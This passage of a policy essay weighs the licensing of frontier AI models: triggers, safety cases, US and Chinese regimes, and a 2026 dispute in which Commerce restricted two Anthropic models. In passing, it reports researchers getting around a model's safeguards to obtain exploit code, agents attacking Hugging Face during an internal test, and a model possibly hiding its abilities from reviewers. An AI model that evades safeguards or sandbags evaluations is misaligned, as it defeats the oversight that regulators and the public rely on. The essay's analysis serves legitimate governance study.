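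6. The regulator attaches conditions. The developer might have to verify who its customers are before they can use the model's hacking abilities, for example.
7. The developer reports incidents, and the regulator inspects its logs. If the developer materially changes the model or its safeguards, it has to apply again.
8. If the developer breaks a condition, or the model turns out to be more dangerous than anyone thought, the regulator suspends or withdraws the licence. The developer can appeal.

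The conditions attached to a licence would probably matter more than refusals, though refusals would get the most attention. A regulator that could only approve or refuse a model would be under great pressure to approve a product worth billions. If it could approve a narrow release and widen it later, it could be more cautious. The threat of losing the licence would give the developer a reason to keep to the conditions.

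### Training, release or the whole company

A licence to train is the earliest check, so it could prevent harm during internal use, but officials have to decide before anyone knows what the model can do. With a licence to deploy, they can examine the finished model. Such a licence wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, though, because the agents were running in an internal test. A law could cover such tests by counting internal use as deployment. A licence to operate covers the company as a whole, including its management and security, and may involve little scrutiny of any particular model.

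Registration and notification are weaker duties. The easiest way to tell them from a licence is to ask what happens if officials never reply.

| Requirement | What the developer does | If officials never reply |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Gives its name and basic details of its models | It carries on |
| Notification | Tells officials before it acts, and may have to wait a set time | It goes ahead when the time is up |
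| Licence to train | Asks permission to start a large training run | It can't start |
| Licence to deploy | Asks permission to release a model | It can't release the model |
| Licence to operate | Asks permission to be an AI developer at all | It can't do business |

The Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report their largest training runs but did not require them to wait for approval. The California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026) summarises a proposed ballot initiative under which companies would submit a safety plan and notify a new state commission before expanding a system's capabilities.

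Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework is at the other extreme, combining a licence to operate with a licence to deploy. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority. Both would have to seek approval again every ten years. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release. The framework, which is not yet a bill, doesn't define "AI company", so it is unclear which businesses would need a charter. Having Congress vote on each large company would also make approval depend more on politics than on evidence.

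Nuclear power shows the danger of licensing in stages. For decades, an American company needed one permit to build a reactor and another to run it. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion but never entered commercial service, largely because state and county officials refused to take part in evacuation planning. In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission introduced a combined licence, which settles most questions before construction starts. AI developers would like the same certainty before paying for a training run, but they can't have all of it, because engineers can predict a reactor's behaviour from its design far better than anyone can predict a new model's abilities. When officials license the training, they could at least specify which tests the finished model will have to pass.

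### Choosing a trigger

Training compute is the easiest trigger to apply, because the developer and its cloud provider can estimate it before training starts. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26.

Suppose an AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours, or 145 days on 20,000 chips, and cost roughly $140 million. A run of 10^25 operations would take the same chips about two weeks and cost about $14 million. Several hundred organisations could afford the smaller run, but far fewer could afford the larger.

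A compute trigger misses a dangerous model trained with less compute than the threshold. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. Developers can also make a model more capable without adding much to its training compute, by training a small model on a large one's answers or letting a finished model spend longer on each problem. A compute trigger might also catch a harmless model, such as a huge video generator that couldn't help anyone build a weapon. The EU partly corrects for both errors by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold and letting a developer above it argue that its model is harmless.

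Measured capability is much closer to what legislators care about. But nobody can measure it until the model exists, so it can't directly determine whether a developer needs a licence to train that model. A law could instead require a training licence for the successor to any model that came close to a threshold for dangerous capability. Capability tests are also unreliable, especially if the developer runs them and wants to avoid needing a licence.

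*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating companies that spend heavily on AI research and development, for example $1 billion a year, rather than individual models. A company couldn't avoid the rules by splitting its work among several smaller models, and officials could look at internal use, security and research methods. The proposal addresses which companies to regulate and doesn't depend on licensing. Its main weakness is that it could miss a small company that makes a breakthrough cheaply or copies a rival's methods. It would also cover a large company that spends its money on harmless research.

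Some proposals combine triggers. Anthropic's draft federal bill builds on a framework that covers a developer only if its models are very large and it has annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Requiring both size and money exempts small developers, but it would leave a dangerous model uncovered if it was cheap to build. It would be better to use compute or spending to decide who has to test and report, and capability to decide who needs a licence. A small developer would then need a licence if its model turned out to be dangerous, although officials might learn of the danger late.

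### Safety cases and the burden of proof

In a safety case, the developer makes a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that a developer could use:

- the model is unable to cause a catastrophe;
- outside controls would stop it if it tried;
- it is trustworthy enough not to try, even though it could;
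- a more capable AI adviser, which people have good reason to trust, judges it to be safe.

In the cyberattack example, a model that has reached the threshold is by definition able to do serious harm, so the developer can't use the first argument. It might instead claim that its filters would block attackers and that it would catch any who got through. The reviewers would try to break the filters and check how quickly staff responded to real alerts. If they found that staff left alerts unread at weekends, the claim about catching attackers would fail, and the developer would have to fix the problem or narrow the release.

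The burden of proof decides what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, which is common with AI. Under a licensing law the developer loses, because it has to show that the risk is acceptable, whereas under Anthropic's draft bill the government would lose. As Baker Botts describes the bill, only the Commerce Department could block a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington. The danger would have to be foreseeable, imminent and serious enough to cause over $1 billion in damage or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from the developer's control. These limits protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but the government would have to build its case from evidence held mostly by the company.

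Placing the burden of proof on the developer doesn't guarantee a good argument. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the task as paperwork. AI developers could easily make the same mistakes after releasing several models without a disaster. Regulators could counter this by asking for the strongest evidence against release as well as the evidence for it.

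### Proposals since 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), some of whose authors worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, was an early and detailed case for this kind of oversight. It gave three reasons why ordinary product rules might fail: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse after release, and models can spread quickly through theft or open publication. It proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and enforcement of the standards, possibly through licences to train or deploy models. It suggested that licensing might be too burdensome for the models of that time but could become justified if the risks grew severe enough.

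In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate hearing that he favoured an agency to license the most capable models. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of AI for risky uses such as facial recognition. To get and keep a licence, a developer would have to manage risks, test models before release, and report incidents. The framework set no technical threshold, so "sophisticated" could have come to cover most of the industry within a couple of years.

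In 2024, Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to be ready to license exceptionally capable systems and also to limit their autonomy in important social roles, so that permission to release a model wouldn't cover every use of it.

The senators' 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, is more specific but less like a licence. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them, or pay at least $1 million for each day of violation. They would also have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. But they would not have to pass the tests. A developer could cooperate fully, get an alarming result and still release the model, unless Congress later adopted the permanent rules that the bill asks the department to draft.

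### California's cap on AI-run AI research

California's November 2026 report proposes giving the state power to limit recursive self-improvement without licensing each model. The Governor of California describes recursive self-improvement as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. According to Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, companies would have to report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems that do AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable.

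Whether a company complies with a cap would depend on what officials count. Suppose AI agents that plan and analyse experiments use 2% of a company's computing power, and the experiments they launch use another 40%. Under a 10% cap, the company complies if officials count only the agents, but far exceeds the cap if they also count the experiments. Wiblin warns that companies could also relabel their research. An agent that fixes faulty training code might be doing AI research or routine maintenance.

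A cap on the share of computing power used for AI-run research also doesn't limit the total. Under a 20% cap, a company that tripled its computing power in a year could triple the amount it used for this research. A limit on the absolute amount would avoid this, but it would go out of date as chips and methods improved. It might also be easier to evade by moving work to another company.

Commentators disagree about whether a cap is needed. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, found good evidence that AI was rapidly taking over AI research. They were less sure how much this would speed up AI progress or whether it would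 cause severe risks. They would set danger thresholds in advance, then give any company that crossed one incentives to move resources to safer work. Wiblin wants faster action because he thinks AI could be doing almost all the work of developing its successors by the summer of 2027.

The quarterly reports seem worth having regardless of who is right. They would cost companies very little and show whether the share of AI-run research was rising slowly or suddenly. The cap has weaker political support. Wiblin notes that when Governor-elect Becerra welcomed the report, he mentioned standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority, but not the cap.

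### China's filing system

In China, officials examine many AI services before the public can use them. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in effect since 15 August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing from any provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. The company applies to its provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and the national office makes the final decision. Although the process is officially called a "filing", it works much like a licence to deploy, because a company can't launch such a service until it completes the process.

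A technical standard from February 2024 set out what companies had to show. It listed 31 risks, including content that undermines state power, discrimination, and violations of privacy and commercial rights. When testers asked the model at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a separate set that it ought to answer. The 5% limit is sensible, because a developer could otherwise pass by building a model that refused almost everything.

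By the end of 2024 the CAC had approved 302 services. A product built on an approved model usually needs only a simpler registration. China's experience is evidence that a government can review hundreds of AI services before release without stopping the industry. But it is much easier to check whether a chatbot avoids forbidden political subjects than whether it would deceive its developer. The rules also exempt research and internal use, and they apply to services for the Chinese public, so they don't obviously cover publishing model weights. The CAC lists the services it approves but doesn't appear to publish refusals, so it is hard to judge how strict the review is.

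### Eighteen days in June

In May 2026 the Trump administration considered requiring government clearance before the release of some frontier models. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to the review of new medicines, according to Mondaq's *How AI Governance Is Being Built In Real Time*. The executive order of 2 June rejected compulsory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence for two models it had already released.

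On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was released to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed the findings to the Treasury secretary.

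Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the government's letter, sent at 5:21 pm on 12 June, as an order to suspend access for all foreign nationals. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the formal requirement was that Anthropic obtain a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of the models, including to a foreign person anywhere in the world. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it quickly switched both models off for everyone, although the government hadn't formally ordered a worldwide shutdown.

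On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had decided that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for them, according to his letter, which Reddie (2026) quotes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement altogether, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks" the models now presented, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Rasser dates Fable 5's return to the same day, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) shows that customers got it back on 1 July.

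The two sides disagree about whether the withdrawal was justified. Anthropic reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The most important question is whether the technique gave attackers anything new, and outsiders have only Anthropic's account of that because the government has not published its technical evidence.

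Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also stops harmless coding requests more often. It reported that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong. If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the models had to come off the market. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had approved Fable 5 before its release. In its statements, Anthropic confirms the earlier testing but doesn't claim approval.

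Whatever the technical merits, the procedure lacked almost everything a licensing law should provide. The Commerce Department had published no threshold, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that none had to (S&P Global, 2026). Two Democrats and two Republicans asked the department what evidence it had used, what Anthropic had to do to get the restriction lifted, and who would decide (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

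The legal basis was also doubtful. The department relied on powers over exports, but when a foreigner uses a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country. Rasser cites a legal analysis that makes this point. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority, and the government withdrew the requirement a week later. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes a similar intervention, a government decision to restrict access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

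Anthropic objected to the procedure, not the idea that a government could block a model. It wants that power to be based in statute and the process to be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its draft bill would provide for this but would put the burden of proof on the government.

### Twenty applications

Even a fair review will make mistakes, and a small hypothetical shows how they add up. Suppose developers apply to release 20 models in a year, of which two are truly dangerous. The regulator could run a lenient, moderate or strict review:

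| Review | Dangerous models it misses | Safe models it wrongly holds back | Dangerous models released | Safe models held back | Chance of at least one dangerous release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50% | 5% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 75% |
| Moderate | 20% | 15% | 0.4 | 2.7 | 36% |
| Strict | 5% | 40% | 0.1 | 7.2 | 10% |

These figures are averages over many such years and assume that the review's errors on different models are independent. Under the moderate review, the regulator would hold back an average of 4.3 models, of which 2.7 (63%) would be safe. Most developers who were refused a license would therefore be right to complain, even though the review was fairly accurate, because safe models are much more common than dangerous ones.

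Stricter review also holds back more safe models for each additional dangerous one it stops. Moving from the lenient to the moderate review stops an additional 0.6 dangerous models and holds back an additional 1.8 safe ones, or three safe models for each dangerous one. Moving from moderate to strict holds back 15 safe models for each additional dangerous one stopped. That ratio is worth accepting if the danger is a pandemic but not if it is a minor fraud.

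Two moderate reviews would work better than a single strict one. If the regulator released a model only when two independent teams approved it, an average of 0.08 dangerous models would get through and 5.0 safe ones would wait, both lower than under the strict review. But the second review adds almost nothing if both teams make the same mistakes, either because they use the same flawed test or because the model hides its abilities from both.

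Nobody knows how often licensing decisions about frontier models would be wrong, and officials would learn this slowly. They would rarely find out whether a model they held back was safe. They could estimate how often they would approve dangerous models by secretly submitting test models with known dangerous abilities, much as Gujarat's regulator re-checked its auditors' readings.

Time pressure can make a review less accurate. American drug regulators have worked to deadlines since 1992, when Congress let them charge companies for reviews. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that medicines approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, including withdrawal from the market. Staff at the Food and Drug Administration disputed the data. An AI licensing law also needs deadlines, because a regulator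 without one could block a model by doing nothing. But officials should be able to stop the clock when a developer's evidence is incomplete, so that they aren't rushed into approving the model.

### Who would escape, and who would gain

In *Licensing Is Neither Feasible Nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks* (2023), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the cost of building a given model falls too quickly for any government to restrict it to a few licence holders for long. Criminals and hostile states wouldn't apply for licences, so honest developers would bear the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into defending the things that attackers target, such as computer networks. They also argue that safety depends heavily on how people use a model. The June dispute illustrates this, since security staff look for software flaws every day, as attackers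 do.

In the hypothetical, if one of the two dangerous models came from a developer that never applied for a license, even the moderate review would leave an average of 1.2 dangerous models in circulation instead of 0.4. Anthropic's finding that Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the exploit suggests that holding back one American model may do little when other models have the same ability.

The best reply is that delay has value. The largest training runs still need data centres that are expensive and hard to hide, so licensed developers are likely to reach a new dangerous ability first. If others take a year to catch up, defenders can use that time to repair the weaknesses that the first model found. Licensing therefore complements the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. It works much less well if rivals catch up in weeks, or if there is no practical defence against the harm.

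*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) raises a more practical objection. It argues that disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing can each be a poor match for the problem they are meant to solve and for the institution that has to carry them out. A licensing agency must be able to define "safe enough" and recognise it, but there is no agreed definition for frontier AI, and few officials are qualified to apply one. An agency in that position may check what is easy to measure, or approve the models submitted with the most paperwork. Its licences could also give the public more confidence in a model than the evidence supports.

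A government can reduce this problem by licensing only models with specific abilities, such as giving substantial help with biological weapons. Officials might then manage the handful of reviews needed each year, though they would still need specialists. If a legislature won't pay for specialists, it would probably do better to require audits and incident reports, which produce some information even when officials lack the expertise to judge a whole safety case.

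Critics also worry about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. Large developers would have the most contact with officials and the greatest influence on technical standards. Altman's early support for licensing made some people suspect that OpenAI wanted to keep competitors out. Rasser replies that refusing to create an agency doesn't prevent capture. In June, one large company's unpublished claim about another company's product prompted government action within about a day. He wants Congress to create a review agency with its own legal powers, proper funding and safeguards against capture, and he wants every developer to go through the same process.

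Political misuse may be the greater danger. Three months before the June order, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on how its models could be used. Rasser thinks an observer could reasonably conclude that personal animosity played some part in the June order, though his argument doesn't depend on it. A president with control over AI licences could punish a company for its criticism without mentioning politics. Published criteria, written reasons and quick access to a court would make this harder, and Congress could protect the agency's head from dismissal, if the courts allow it. None of these protections existed in June. They would have to be strong in a licensing law, because it would make the power permanent.

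The effect on new companies depends mainly on where the threshold is. A $1 million audit adds less than 1% to the cost of a $140 million training run, but about 7% to the cost of a $14 million run. A cheaper model that crossed a capability threshold could cost less than its own audit. Delay may hurt more, since a start-up with one product can run out of money during a six-month review, while a large company has other products to sell. A public fund could pay for small developers' audits, and the regulator could review their applications before those of larger companies. Neither measure would help a small company that can't protect a dangerous model, but licensing is meant to exclude such companies.

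Open-weight models are harder to license. A regulator can't monitor how people use a model they have downloaded, and withdrawing the licence doesn't delete their copies. Approval is therefore irreversible, so the regulator would have to demand much stronger evidence than for a model that stays on the developer's servers. It could license the model for online use first and allow the developer to publish the weights after, say, six months without a serious incident. That would delay outside research, and the online record would be weak evidence about what people could do with the model once they had removed its safeguards.

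Foreign developers could avoid a national licence to train a model, but not necessarily a licence to deploy it. A government can require approval for any service sold in its market, wherever the company trained the model. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI already apply to foreign developers in this way. Requiring approval protects domestic customers from an unsafe product, but not from an attacker abroad who uses it.

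Rasser proposes that allied countries recognise each other's reviews, so that a developer wouldn't have to repeat the process in each one. Companies would then have less reason to move, and countries could share scarce specialists. But each country would rely on the least careful reviewer in the group, so the members would need to inspect one another's work. China's filing system is unlikely to qualify soon, because it was designed mainly to control what chatbots tell the public. Agreement with Beijing on catastrophic risks would have to start with much simpler steps, such as a list of the abilities that both governments consider too dangerous to release.
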